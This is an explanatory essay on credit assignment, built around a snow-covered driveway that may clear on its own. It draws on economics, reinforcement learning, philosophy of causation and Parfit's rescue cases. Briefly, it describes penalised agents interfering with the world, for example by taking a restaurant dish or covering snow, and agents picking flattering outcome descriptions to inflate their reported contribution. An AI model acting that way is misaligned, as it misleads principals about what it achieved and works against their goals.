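# When should an agent count outcomes that will happen anyway as its own work?

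## Outcomes that need no help, and three questions about them

Many goals are reached whether or not the person or program assigned to them does anything. Snow melts, for example, or a colleague fixes the bug first. The result is then weak evidence of what that person or program did, and so a poor basis for paying them, training them or trusting them with the next job. Several fields have their own version of this problem. Economists study employers who see results but not effort, and philosophers ask what it is for one event to cause another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, try to work out which actions earned a reward.

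The owner of a snow-covered driveway asks an agent, which might be a hired hand or a robot with a shovel, to have it clear by 5 pm. The afternoon is mild, so the driveway will be clear by then with probability 0.80 even if the agent does nothing. If the agent shovels, the probability is 0.98. A clear driveway is worth 10 units to the owner, and shovelling subtracts 2. At 5 pm the owner looks out and sees that the driveway is clear.

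That look shows whether the owner has got what they wanted, but not whether the agent brought it about. Neither answer settles whether anyone should reward or charge the agent for what happened. People tend to run these three questions together because in most jobs the answers agree. A kitchen, for example, doesn't get tiled unless someone tiles it. Here the answers can differ. We can sort a hundred such afternoons by what the sun and the shovel would do, assuming for now that shovelling never leaves a driveway worse than the sun alone would have left it.

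| Kind of afternoon | Out of 100 | Clear if the agent does nothing? | Clear if the agent shovels? | Does shovelling make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is enough | 80 | yes | yes | no |
| The sun falls short, the shovel makes up the rest | 18 | no | yes | yes |
| Too much snow for either | 2 | no | no | no |

An agent that shovels every time delivers 98 clear driveways, and the owner would have had 80 of them anyway. (The two probabilities do not quite fix the split. If shovelling sometimes packs the snow into ice that the sun would otherwise have cleared, the shovel could be decisive on as many as 20 afternoons, but no more.)

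How to reward the agent is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the reward is for. Over the hundred afternoons, the shovelling agent spends 200 on labour and adds clear driveways worth 180, so rewarding it for the 18 afternoons when the shovel was decisive encourages a habit that loses money. An agent that left the snow alone on a day when it melted brought nothing about, but it made the slightly better choice given the odds, with an expected value of 8.0 against 7.8 for shovelling, which is some reason to reward it. If the owner promised a flat fee for an afternoon's shovelling, the owner owes the fee for all hundred afternoons, whether or not the snow would have melted anyway.

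### What the principal can see

The owner in the example is a *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from economics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Jensen and Meckling defined an agency relationship in 1976 as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. AI developers have since borrowed the term. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists Claude's principals as the company itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users.

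The economists worried about hidden action, where the principal observes the outcome but not the conduct that produced it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the usual consequence among people. One party makes the effort and the other gets the result, so if nobody can observe the effort, it is rational to cut corners.

Snow that melts by itself makes this much worse. Suppose the owner pays a bonus *b* for every clear driveway and the agent bears the cost of shovelling. The agent can expect 0.98*b* − 2 if it shovels and 0.80*b* if it stays indoors, so the bonus motivates it to shovel only when 0.18*b* exceeds 2. That requires a bonus above about 11.1, which is more than the 10 the driveway is worth. Most of any bonus the owner could sensibly offer would pay for snow melting by itself. A program may not mind effort as a hired worker does, but its principal can't tell any better from the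 driveway alone what it did.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for this, which Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, here the depth of the snow, the temperature and the hour. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and a *reward* is a number that measures how good it is to take a given action in a given state. The *value* of a policy is the total reward expected from following it. A Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time, combines states, actions and rewards with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and assumes the agent can see its current state. Those probabilities account for the melting, because the state changes at every step whether or not the agent shovels.

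The agent must also have the option of doing nothing, which researchers call the *no-op*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest in *Low-impact agency* that a system that acts by producing text could use an empty string. The *default course* is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. In the driveway case, this means the agent takes the no-op at every step until five.

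A *baseline* is the state or course of events with which one compares the actual result. It could be the default course, or the driveway as it lay at noon, under a foot of snow. Some baseline is always needed, because describing an agent's effect means describing a difference from something. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) tries to define an AI that changes little, and its baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on.

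Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's illustration the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. In the driveway example, it can also make finishing sooner look like a contribution. If the sun would clear the driveway in 17 steps and shoveling clears it in 15, the discounted value of the clear driveway rises from 8.4 to 8.6, even though an owner who gets home at five gains nothing.

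The usual way to write a goal into this framework is to pay 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. In Murphy's notation, with *s* for the state, *a* for the action and *g* for the goal:

R(s, a | g) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

The action appears on the left side of the equation but does not affect the right side, so the agent gets the same reward whether the sun or the shovel produces the outcome.

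This matters little if the agent already knows the probabilities and counts its own effort against the total. It will compare 7.8 for shovelling with 8.0 for leaving the snow alone and choose correctly, because both totals include the share the sun provides. It becomes a problem when the agent has to learn those numbers from experience, or when somebody reads the total as a record of what the agent achieved.

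### The counterfactual contribution

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The *counterfactual contribution* of an agent is a subtraction built on one:

contribution = value of what happened − value of what would have happened without the agent

Shovelling raises the probability of a clear driveway from 0.80 to 0.98, a gain of 0.18. A clear driveway is worth 10, so the expected gain is 1.8, and subtracting the cost of 2 leaves −0.2. The 1.8 is an average. On any one afternoon, the contribution before cost is 10 if the driveway is clear only because of the shovelling, and 0 otherwise. The owner cannot tell which, because only the result with shovelling is visible. The result without it has to be estimated from a forecast, a model or a trial in which the agent does nothing.

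The formula was already in use in 1999, when Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* described an experiment with 168 agents. One way of rewarding an agent was to take the whole group's reward and subtract what the group would have received with that agent's part held at a fixed value. The subtraction removes some of the noise from the other 167 agents. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains that such a difference is positive if the agent's action improved matters for the group, negative if it made them worse, and small if the agent hardly took part.

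*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the same subtraction to actions within a single run. It takes the return the agent got and subtracts the return the agent would have got if a "baseline policy" had chosen some of the actions. The baseline can be doing nothing, but the paper mentions other options, such as random choice, a fixed reference policy and the agent's own usual behaviour. Shovelling contributes 1.8 when the baseline is doing nothing. If the baseline is a coin toss between shovelling and doing nothing, the driveway would have been clear with probability 0.89, and the contribution falls to 0.9. If the baseline is the agent's usual behaviour and it shovels every day, shovelling today contributes nothing. Each figure is correct for its own baseline, so a report of an agent's contribution is close to meaningless unless it names the baseline.

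### Why a designer should care

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions, or which agents, a reward is due to. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that crediting the wrong actions misleads the learner and can slow it down. Li and colleagues tested for this in a toy problem with two branches. One branch ends in a reward that depends on the agent's last action, and the other ends in a coin toss that gives a reward of 1 or 0 whatever the agent does last. Several prominent methods gave the last action some credit on the coin-toss branch, where it deserves none.

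An agent that takes credit for every good outcome that follows its actions is liable to become superstitious. The term goes back to a 1948 experiment that Skinner reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, regardless of what the birds did. Six of the eight developed distinct rituals. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, did it more as a result, and so was more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. In fact, "the food would appear as often if the pigeon did nothing". After Skinner stopped the clock, one bird made more than 10,000 hopping responses before it more or less gave up.

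The pigeons may not have been superstitious, though. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews the later experiments, which recorded the birds' behaviour more systematically. Different pigeons behaved much alike, in ways that resemble ordinary foraging. If each had picked up a ritual by accident, one would expect their behaviour to vary more. Pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food also tended to peck much less, often hardly at all, once the food came whether or not they pecked.

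Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) give a better example in *"Superstition" in the Network*. They trained software agents on a game in which a player can hand 3 points to a banker and get 5 back 30 ticks later. All five agents learned to pay the banker, run to a far corner of the board, wait there for the money and run back. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom, though the corner had no effect on the payout. The researchers guess that each agent had wandered off early in training and happened to be in that spot when the money came. They also noticed that the walk took about as long as the payout, so going to the corner may have been partly a way to time it. Either way, the agents were under little pressure to drop the detour, because it delayed the next investment but didn't stop the money from coming.

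Commercial developers also run into this problem. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes computer players for a team sports game. Every member of a team receives the same reward, and a penalty whenever the other team earns one. The developers expected this to cause superstition, so they increased the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each learning step. Presumably, over enough play, reward that has nothing to do with an action turns up as often without the action as with it. But this only helps if the agent sometimes doesn't take the action. A driveway agent that shovels every afternoon will see a clear driveway 98 times in 100, and has no way to learn that the driveway would have been clear 80 of those times without shoveling.

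Penalizing the agent for every change creates the opposite problem. Designers who worry about side effects sometimes subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for changes to the world. If the penalty covers every difference from the world's initial state, it includes changes the agent didn't cause, and the agent can reduce the penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this *interference* with a toy restaurant where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. In the driveway example, the agent might put up a tarpaulin to keep the sun off the snow.

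A designer has to avoid both mistakes, and it helps to work in order. The first step is to test whether the agent brought the outcome about at all. The second is to divide the credit if something else would have done the job in the agent's place. Both steps depend on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, so the designer next has to choose that baseline deliberately, allowing for delayed effects. Only then is the difference from the baseline worth training on. Once trained, the agent still has to decide whether to shovel the driveway, and when it reports that the driveway is clear, somebody has to check that report against a run in which the agent stayed indoors.

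## Testing whether the agent brought the outcome about

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all have tests for whether somebody brought an outcome about, and some are much harder to pass than others. The easiest test compares what happened on one afternoon with one alternative. An agent with only a shovel never passes the hardest test.

### The but-for test

An action passes the *but-for test* if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds the idea in Hume, who wrote in 1748 of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most common test of causation in tort law, where one person seeks damages from another. In an English case of the 1960s, a hospital doctor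 declined to see a night-watchman who had been vomiting since he drank some tea. The tea contained arsenic, and the man died. The judge thought the doctor negligent, but found that the man would have died even with prompt treatment, so the hospital was not liable for his death.

The owner of the driveway can reason the same way. Shovelling made the difference on 18 of the 98 afternoons that ended with a clear driveway. An owner who sees a clear driveway and knows that the agent shovelled should therefore put the probability that the shovelling mattered at 18 in 98, or about 0.18.

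To test whether an action made a difference, the comparison should keep the past as it was up to the moment of action and remove only the action. David Lewis, who published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, made the comparison this way. Suppose the agent shovels snow only on cold days. If we imagine that it had stayed indoors, the day stays cold and only the shovelling disappears. Lewis ruled out "backtracking", which would infer that the day must have been mild, so the snow would have melted anyway and the shovelling made no difference. Anyone who estimates the default course from old records can make the same mistake, because the days on which this agent did nothing were the warm ones.

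Lewis also had to allow for chance. If the weather is truly random, there may be no fact about whether this particular driveway would have cleared on its own. In his later version, an outcome therefore depends on an action if the outcome would have been much less likely without the action. The chance of a clear driveway is 0.98 with shovelling and 0.80 without, and it's hard to say whether 0.80 is "much less". The chance of a snowy driveway is 0.02 with shovelling and 0.20 without, a tenfold difference. So this version makes it easier to blame an idle agent for a snowy driveway than to credit a busy one for a clear driveway, although shovelling changes the chance by 18 percentage points in both cases.

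### Acts that nature leaves room for

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defines acting as, in a sense, interfering with the course of nature. Describing an act therefore requires the state before it, the state after it, and the state that would have followed if the agent had stayed passive.

Von Wright writes ~pTp for a change from not-p to p, and d(~pTp) for an agent bringing about that change. If p stands for "the driveway is clear", there are four elementary acts, and each is possible only if events would take one particular course without the agent.

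| Driveway now | Later, if nobody acts | The act that is possible | Symbol | If the agent could do it but doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snowy | snowy | clearing it | d(~pTp) | it lets the snow lie |
| snowy | clear | keeping the snow there | d(~pT~p) | it lets the snow go |
| clear | clear | covering it with snow | d(pT~p) | it lets the driveway stay clear |
| clear | snowy | keeping it clear | d(pTp) | it lets the snow settle |

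The second row describes the mild afternoon. Von Wright's example is a door with a spring that pulls it open whenever it closes. Nobody can open such a door, he argues, though somebody could close it or hold it shut. Likewise, nobody can clear a driveway that is about to clear by itself. An agent can only keep the snow there, for instance with a tarpaulin.

This gives an idle agent something accurate to report. It did not clear the driveway, and it did not refrain from clearing it either, because von Wright says an agent *forbears* only what it is able to do. If it had a tarpaulin to hand and didn't use it, it let the snow melt. That description claims less than "I got the driveway clear", but it isn't empty, because he thinks forbearances have results and consequences just as acts do.

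Von Wright's test is stricter about luck than the but-for test. In his main sense, an agent can do something if it succeeds on most of the occasions when it sets out to do it, and without that ability, what follows from its movements is not the result of an act. The shovelling agent has this ability, since it succeeds on 18 of the 20 afternoons in a hundred when the sun falls short. A robot that once accidentally bumped into the switch for a heater under the driveway would pass the but-for test but fail von Wright's. He is more lenient about rival agents, because "of itself" covers only natural causes. He would say that if two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same time, each has killed the victim.

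The verdict also depends on which two times one compares. Snow that would still be there at a quarter past noon will often melt by five on a mild day. An agent that shovels off a corner between noon and a quarter past has therefore cleared that corner if one compares those two times, but not if one compares noon with five. Von Wright makes a similar point about a person who cools a room by opening a window. The movements are the same, but opening the window and cooling the room are different acts because they have different results. The agent can truthfully say that it moved the snow to the verge on all hundred afternoons, but whether it got the driveway clear for five o'clock is a separate question.

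### Seeing to it that the driveway is clear

Logicians have tried to state such conditions exactly, for example in *stit* logic (short for "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and his collaborators developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains that stit logic models time as a tree, with one past and many possible futures branching from each moment. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. An agent usually can't pick a single history, but its choice rules some out. Its options at a moment therefore divide the histories into groups called *choice cells*.

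Let H be the set of all histories through the present moment, C the cell the agent has chosen, and [φ] the set of histories in H on which the statement φ is true. Two definitions are in common use:

Chellas stit: the agent sees to it that φ if C ⊆ [φ]

Deliberative stit: the agent sees to it that φ if C ⊆ [φ] and [φ] ≠ H

The Chellas version is named after Brian Chellas, who proposed something close to it in 1969. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) notes that his original lacked the assumption that different agents choose independently. John Horty and Belnap set out the deliberative version in 1995. Franz von Kutschera had the idea independently, according to *Restricted Interpolation and Lack Thereof in Stit Logic* (2018).

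Both versions include the positive condition, which requires φ to be true whatever else happens once the agent has chosen. On its own, this condition credits the agent with too much. Let φ be "the driveway is clear at five or it is not". This is true on every history, so [φ] is the whole of H, and every choice cell is a subset of H. Whatever the agent does, it therefore sees to it that the driveway is either clear or not. By the same argument, the agent sees to it that two and two make four and that it snowed last night. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) observes that it is a theorem of basic stit logic that every agent sees to every logical truth. The corresponding logic of duty also obliges every agent to do so, and the paper adds stricter kinds of obligation that an agent can violate.

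The negative condition, [φ] ≠ H, rules out all of these by requiring at least one history through the present moment on which φ is false. Since φ is true throughout the chosen cell, that history must lie in another cell, so the agent must have had another option that did not guarantee φ. If the snow is certain to be gone by five whatever anyone does, no such history exists, and the agent cannot see to it that the driveway is clear.

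The positive condition causes more trouble in the actual driveway case. On 2 afternoons in 100, there is too much snow for the shovel. If it is not yet settled at noon whether this is one of those afternoons, some histories in the "shovel" cell end with snow on the driveway. The agent then never counts as seeing to it that the driveway is clear, even on afternoons when its shoveling plainly clears it.

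Without those two afternoons, the answer reverses, because shovelling guarantees a clear driveway and doing nothing might leave snow on it. So the agent sees to it that the driveway is clear every time it shovels, including on the 80 afternoons when the sun would have cleared it anyway. The negative condition depends on what was settled when the agent chose, whereas the but-for test depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. An outcome with a default probability of 0.80, or even 0.999, is not yet settled. Deliberative stit therefore filters out outcomes that are certain anyway, but not ones that are merely very likely.

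### What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

A *Cartesian frame* uses a grid to describe the same kind of situation. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, introduced the idea in 2020. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world a·e for each option a and environment e. Here the rows are the agent's options and the columns are kinds of afternoon.

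| | Sun is enough | Sun falls short | Too much snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | clear | clear | snowy |
| Do nothing | clear | snowy | snowy |

An outcome, such as "the driveway is clear", is a set S of possible worlds. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines three things an agent may be able to do about it:

Ensure: some a in A gives a·e ∈ S for every e in E

Prevent: some a in A gives a·e ∉ S for every e in E

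Control: the agent can both ensure S and prevent S

In the grid, the agent can ensure a clear driveway if some row contains only "clear", and can prevent one if some row contains no "clear". Neither row meets either condition. Deep snow in the last column keeps the top row from being all "clear", and sun in the first column puts a "clear" in the bottom row.

Without the last column, the agent can ensure a clear driveway by shovelling but can't prevent one, because doing nothing doesn't stop the sun. So it does not control whether the driveway is clear, though deliberative stit would credit it every time. With a tarpaulin, the agent would have control, because the table would gain a row containing only "snowy". But the agent would be no better at getting rid of snow. It would only have gained the power to keep snow there, which is the interference a designer wants to avoid. Control is a reasonable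 measure of how much depends on an agent's choice, but a poor measure of how much good the agent did.

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly limits the framework to what an agent could do, not what it does or should do, so it wasn't meant for grading a finished job. Its standard for control can also be very strict. In one of his examples, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella in a world where a meteor may strike before the agent is born. The agent can neither prevent nor ensure the meteor, so under the framework it controls nothing, not even its umbrella. Garrabrant's remedy is to assume the meteor doesn't strike, which puts the umbrella back under the agent's control. Dropping the column for deep snow likewise assumed away a condition the agent couldn't control.

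*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) weakens the requirement with *manageability*, which requires an agent to ensure an outcome only to a stated degree of certainty. In the driveway example, shovelling meets a standard of 0.95 but doing nothing does not. Both meet a standard of 0.75, so an agent could count as managing the driveway while doing nothing.

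### Shovelling before the sun gets there

After a lighter fall of snow, the agent starts shovelling the driveway early and finishes at noon. The sun would have melted all the snow by one. When the owner gets home at five, the driveway is clear, but it would have been clear by then anyway, so the shovelling fails the but-for test. The sun fails it too, because the agent would have done the job without it. If only things that pass the test were causes, neither the agent nor the sun would have cleared the driveway. But the agent did clear it, by shovelling the snow into a heap on the verge.

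This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces the outcome before a waiting second cause can. Lewis tried to deal with it by looking for a chain of causes. In his example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. Her taking aim fails the but-for test because he would have fired if she hadn't. But once her bullet is in the air, he has given up, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet in turn depends on her taking aim, and these two steps form a chain from her aim to the death.

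The driveway case has no such half-way point. Until noon the sun could still finish the job, so the driveway's being clear at five doesn't depend on any stage of the shovelling. Philosophers call this *late* pre-emption. In Ned Hall's standard case, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* in 2001 that copes with these cases, and revised it in 2005. It starts from a list of variables and equations that state how each depends on the others. For the driveway, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

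Shovelled = 1

Warm = 1

Removed = Shovelled

Melted = Warm and not Removed

Clear = Removed or Melted

The fourth equation represents the pre-emption, because the sun can melt only snow that the agent hasn't already removed. Solving the equations in order gives Removed = 1, Melted = 0 and Clear = 1. For the but-for test, we change Shovelled to 0 and solve them again. Removed is then 0, so Melted becomes 1, and the driveway is still clear.

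The sun did not actually melt the snow, so we hold Melted at 0 and change Shovelled to 0. Nothing then removes or melts the snow, so Clear becomes 0. With Melted held fixed, the clear driveway depends on the shovelling, which therefore counts as a cause. The warm afternoon does not, because changing Warm to 0 leaves Removed at 1 and the driveway clear, even if we hold other facts at their actual values.

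Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the rule for which facts one may hold fixed. Under his definition, an action is a cause of an outcome if both happened, if the outcome would not have happened without the action while some set of other facts stayed *as they actually were*, and if the proposed cause has no superfluous parts. The but-for test is the special case in which one holds no other facts fixed.

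So the agent that shovels every afternoon is an actual cause of a clear driveway on all 98 afternoons that end with one, provided it always finishes before the sun would, but it is a but-for cause on only 18 of them. I don't think either number is a mistake, since the agent did the work 98 times and the work was needed 18 times. Confusing them could waste effort, however, because an owner who rewards actual causation gives the agent a reason to hurry out on mild mornings and shovel snow before it melts.

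Critics have objected that the verdict depends on the model. If someone leaves out Removed and Melted and writes Clear = Shovelled or Warm, the sun and the shovel play identical roles, and on the 2015 definition neither is a cause alone, only the two together. Halpern concedes that in the bottle case he and Pearl had to add variables for whose rock hit before the definition could distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. A sceptic will say that the answer comes from the modeller's choice of variables rather than from the definition.

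Halpern and Hitchcock reply in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that choosing variables is a skill, and that people can give reasons for preferring one model to another. That seems right for the driveway. The short model can't distinguish snow that somebody lifted from snow that melted, and anyone can tell the difference by looking for the heap. But this makes an agent's claim to have caused something only as reliable as the model behind it, so the agent shouldn't choose the model.

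Another worry is that the definition counts too many things as causes. If the idle agent has its tarpaulin again but does nothing on a mild day, the snow melts. The driveway would not have been clear if the agent had covered it, so the agent's restraint is a cause of the clear driveway, and so is the restraint of every passer-by who could have covered it. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a houseplant that dies while its owner is away. The plant would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered it, but few people blame the Queen. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) adds information about what is normal, so that far-fetched alternatives count for less. Covering a driveway to preserve the snow is far-fetched, so the idle agent loses its credit, though a robot known to cover driveways habitually might keep some.

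Researchers still disagree about how to define causation. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) notes that the meanings of "pre-emption" and "overdetermination" have remained elusive. He defines both without assuming a particular theory of causation, derives a constraint he calls the principle of presumption, and argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it. Sander Beckers has proposed an alternative in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In 2025 he extended his work to models that include chance, which seem necessary for weather. Halpern's 2015 version is still in use, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on it.

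### Clear at five, or clear from noon

A simpler way to identify the agent's contribution is to describe the outcome more exactly. Without the shovelling, the driveway would still have been clear at five, but it would not have been clear from noon. "The driveway was clear from noon" therefore passes the plain but-for test without holding any other facts fixed.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) moves between coarse and fine descriptions of the same worlds, and treats two options as the same act if they lead to the same world in every environment. When the snow is certain to melt by one, and the description records only whether the driveway is clear at five, shovelling and doing nothing are the same act, and the agent has no control over the outcome. If the description also records when the driveway became clear, they are different acts. Shovelling makes the driveway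 clear from noon in every environment, and doing nothing never does. The agent can therefore both ensure and prevent that outcome, so it controls whether the driveway is clear from noon.

If outcomes are described in enough detail, any agent can be said to have contributed to any of them. Lewis considered treating events as *fragile*, so that a death a minute later would be a different death, but decided against doing so in every case. Otherwise, if a poison worked more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. We would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay, but not that it caused the fire. By the same standard, the agent caused the driveway to be clear an hour early, which is a smaller claim than having caused it to be clear.

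In Jonathan Schaffer's account of causation, a causal claim has four parts. It says that one thing *rather than* another caused one outcome *rather than* another. For example, shovelling rather than waiting caused the driveway to be clear from noon rather than from one. This claim is true, but it also makes clear that the shovelling gained only an hour. The extra hour matters only to an owner who can use it, such as one expecting a delivery at half past twelve. The owner should therefore settle how the outcome will be described before the work starts, because an agent that chooses the description afterwards can always find one that makes its work look more important.

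### Measuring the outcome in bits

All of these tests give a yes or a no, which is a crude answer when the sun had an 80 per cent chance of doing the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a graded measure. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, and find the probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome if nothing had been steering towards it. The smaller that probability, the more impressive the result. Taking the logarithm turns it into bits:

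optimisation power = −log₂(probability of an outcome at least this good)

Each additional bit halves the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. In its simplest form, the measure counts the outcomes that are at least as good, so the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does not act or takes some default action.

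A clear driveway scores 1 bit if clear and snowy are counted as equally likely, but only about 0.32 bits, or −log₂(0.80), if we use the default probability of 0.80. A driveway that was certain to clear scores 0. If the sun clears the snow by noon only one day in fifty, an owner who prefers "clear from noon" to "clear by five" should score a driveway that is clear from noon at about 5.6 bits. For an owner who doesn't care about the hour, the score stays at 0.32. This helps guard against flattering descriptions, because extra detail raises the score only if the principal prefers it.

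But a clear driveway scores 0.32 bits whether the agent or the sun clears it. MacDermott scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it might lead to. A snowy driveway scores 0, since any outcome is at least that good. Shovelling leaves the driveway clear with probability 0.98, so its expected score is 0.98 × 0.32, or about 0.315 bits. Doing nothing leaves it clear with probability 0.80, for an expected score of 0.80 × 0.32, or about 0.258. The agent therefore adds roughly 0.06 bits, and reporting 0.315 would also credit it with what the weather would have done anyway.

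Yudkowsky also treats the measure as evidence, since a surprisingly good outcome suggests that something was aiming at it. One commenter on his post objected that the evidence depends on what an optimiser would have achieved as well as on what chance would. If any optimiser around would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one. The same comparison can be made for the driveway, which has a 0.98 probability of being clear if the agent shovelled and 0.80 if it did not, a ratio of 1.225. An owner who gave a 50 per cent chance that the agent had shovelled should raise it to 55 per cent on seeing the driveway clear.

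The measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't reflect how much the owner prefers a clear driveway to a snowy one. MacDermott considers two ways to include the strength of preferences and finds neither satisfactory. The measure also leaves out effort. A commenter on his post imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, though it is no harder to press. The same commenter thought that working out the default distribution was more or less the entire problem, and the driveway example supports this. If a neighbour with a plough usually turns up when the sun doesn't clear the snow, and that raises the default probability to 0.95, the same clear driveway scores only 0.07 bits.

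## Dividing credit when something else would have done it

Suppose the neighbour with the plough turns up while the agent is shovelling, and either of them could have cleared the driveway alone. A clear driveway is still worth 10. If either had been absent, the other would have cleared it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 0. Their contributions add up to 0, although the owner has gained 10. If the snow is much heavier and neither can clear it without the other, each has a contribution of 10, and the two add up to 20, twice what the owner gained.

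The first afternoon is a case of *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes were each enough for the outcome. If the agent had finished before the plough arrived, it would have been a case of pre-emption. The arithmetic is correct on both afternoons. Each figure measures what one party's absence would have changed, and these figures need not add up to the value of the outcome. The mismatch is a problem only when someone has 10 to hand out or wants to know how much of the 10 to put in an agent's record.

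### Equal shares

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) uses two rescue cases to argue against what he calls the share-of-the-total view. This view offers the obvious repair, which is to divide the value by the number of people who helped.

In the first, flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed. If she joins, five people save a hundred, so her share is 20 lives. That is more than 10, so on this view she should join. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so her joining saves no one extra, and the ten people she could have saved die.

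One could amend the view by subtracting from her share whatever her arrival takes from the others' shares. Her arrival reduces each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 4 × 5 = 20. Subtracting this from her own share of 20 leaves her with no credit, so she rightly goes elsewhere.

In the second rescue only four people can reach the platform, so all four are essential, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, so even the amended view implies that she should go elsewhere, and then a hundred people die instead of fifty. The fix is to add what her presence allows the others to achieve, 3 × 25 = 75, which brings her total to 100. After both corrections every rescuer counts as saving all hundred miners, so the view no longer divides credit into shares and measures only each person's counterfactual contribution. Parfit concludes that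 the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people are benefited most.

Parfit accepts that this departs from ordinary speech. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't. Most people would say that saving the life is the greater benefit. Parfit says that for moral purposes it is no benefit, so you should save the arm. Likewise, an agent with time to clear only one of two driveways should clear the one the plough won't reach.

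### What people do together

The same rule looks much worse when applied to harm. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman has made him worse off, so the rule implies that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, or right because the acts together benefit someone.

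This requires a way to tell who belongs to the group. Parfit picks the smallest group such that the harm or benefit would not have occurred if all its members had acted differently. Without the word "smallest", Fred Astaire would count as one of the killers, since the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently. But the smallest group isn't always unique. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, any of the ten possible pairs could have stopped the rescue by staying away.

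Parfit deals with surplus helpers by asking what they knew. In his example, a thousand people have each poured a pint into a water-cart for wounded men in the desert. The cart is full when one more person arrives with a pint, so adding it would only make a pint overflow. If he adds it anyway, each of the thousand earlier givers becomes as dispensable as he is, because the cart would now have been full without any one of them. But they had good reason to think their water would be useful, and he has none. So an agent that began shovelling before it could have known about the plough acted sensibly, though its work turned out to be superfluous, while one that sees the plough at work and joins in anyway doesn't have that excuse.

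Four years later he had changed his mind. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to believe he is about to kill, and that is enough to condemn him. Parfit also rejects the idea of a fixed quantity of blame to share out, since two murderers don't deserve half the blame each. He accepts shares of a benefit only where the average effect of each person's act equals its *marginal* effect, the difference one act makes given all the others. Where the two differ, he uses the marginal effect.

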